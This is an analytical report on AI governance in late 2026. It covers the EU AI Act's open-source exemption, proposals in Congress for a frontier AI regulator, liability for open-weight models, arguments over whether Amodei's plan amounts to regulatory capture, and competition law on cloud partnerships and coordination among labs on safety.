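The AI Act partially exempts open-source models. Their developers need not prepare the technical documentation that regulators and business customers can otherwise demand, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and it applies only if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain scale or charge for some uses.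 DeepSeek's MIT licence would qualify, but Kimi K3's, with its $20 million threshold, probably would not.

People who adapt someone else's model rarely take on the duties of its developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The final fine-tuning for the chat version of Olmo 3, for example, used less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original. The high limit protects people's freedom to modify a model they have downloaded.

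The EU has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the consultancy Enterprise DNA notes. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Enterprise DNA counts 14 different sets of state AI rules and reports that a bill to suspend conflicting ones has stalled. A large company can pay lawyers to follow all 14, but a small one might spend less complying with a single strict law than with several mild ones.

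### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not within the national security agencies.
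- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A regulator could order OpenAI to switch off a closed model after its release, but it would have to block an open-weight model before release. Schiff's approval requirement would let it do so. Approval would then determine whether an American developer could release an open-weight model, and a slow or overcautious regulator could keep a useful model from everyone. Moonshot could publish from China without seeking approval, though American hosts might then be forbidden to offer the model.

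Liability could be harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones, because open-weight developers cannot monitor or correct downloaded copies. If a court held Amazon responsible for a version of Ergo that others had retrained, Amazon would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights. But if developers were not liable for downloaded copies, they could avoid liability by publishing their weights. A workable law would have to divide responsibility among the developer, the person who changed the model and the company that runs it.

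The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to temporarily restrict a closed or open model. It wants Congress to require public notice, court review and perhaps a chance for Congress to overrule the decision. These conditions would have given Anthropic a clearer way to challenge the June controls.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading labs of wanting this.

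In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators. The government would be able to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

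The accusation is plausible on costs, because compliance requirements like an outside audit would take a much larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. A revenue threshold like California's would remove most of this problem, so its size depends largely on whom the final law covers.

The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. It would apply to labs with much stronger models, and 90 days is about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's entire lag behind the closed frontier. A lab that only wanted to protect its lead would not normally propose to wait while others caught up. A less generous explanation is that if every leading lab waits, none loses ground to the others, and each can spread its costs over a longer period. Amodei has also long supported strict controls on chips for China, which would hold back the followers most likely to benefit from a pause.

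The design of the rules matters more than Amodei's motives. The plan would favour incumbents if it required everyone to get a licence, let the labs set the standards, or treated publishing weights as dangerous regardless of how capable the model is. It would constrain incumbents if it applied only to the most capable models and an independent agency published its tests and the reasons for its decisions.

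Rules that already exist provide better evidence of company influence. Powerful technology executives helped stop the May draft of the executive order, and the review period then fell from 90 days to 30. In August, a handful of large companies saw a framework that their smaller competitors could not read. Sacks took part in the May campaign, so critics of regulation have used private influence too. Companies can capture a regulator by weakening its rules as well as by raising barriers to competitors.

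### Competition law

Most of these measures regulate what a developer may do with a model. Competition law can address the concentration of computing power and data, although authorities have so far done more to investigate the links between cloud providers and AI labs than to change them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In January 2025, its staff reported that the deals gave the cloud companies some combination of revenue shares, consultation rights and exclusivity, and required the labs to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and for others to get computing power, and could give the investors sensitive information. They did not propose a case against any of the companies.

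Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and did not open a full investigation into any of them. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The test in merger law is who controls a company, and a lab can depend heavily on a supplier without being legally controlled by it. Marciniak similarly points out that customers may see several competing models that all rely on the same cloud or chip supplier.

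Rules about how cloud companies treat their customers fit this problem better. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special obligations in cloud computing. That November the European Commission opened inquiries into whether to regulate their cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. The EU's Data Act is due to end charges for moving data to another cloud from January 2027. Easier switching would help a start-up that rents a few hundred chips more than a lab that needs a million, because only a few companies can supply that many.

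Competition law also limits how far the labs can cooperate on safety. An agreement among competitors to produce less is normally illegal, because customers pay more and get less. In September 2026, after several AI leaders publicly supported slowing development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow it (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to show more than similar public statements, since companies may reach the same opinion separately.

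Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety without legal risk. Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both can be right, because labs may already share research on testing or warn one another about an attack, while jointly promising to delay new models is legally much riskier. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

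Guidance seems a better choice than a broad antitrust waiver. A waiver would let the few companies with the most compute meet privately and agree on what to release. They might decide together to withhold weights or refuse to sell to a competitor. Regulators could instead list the kinds of information that labs may exchange and require a record of their meetings. If the public interest requires a delay between generations of models, Congress can impose one on every developer above a threshold, so the labs need not agree on one themselves.
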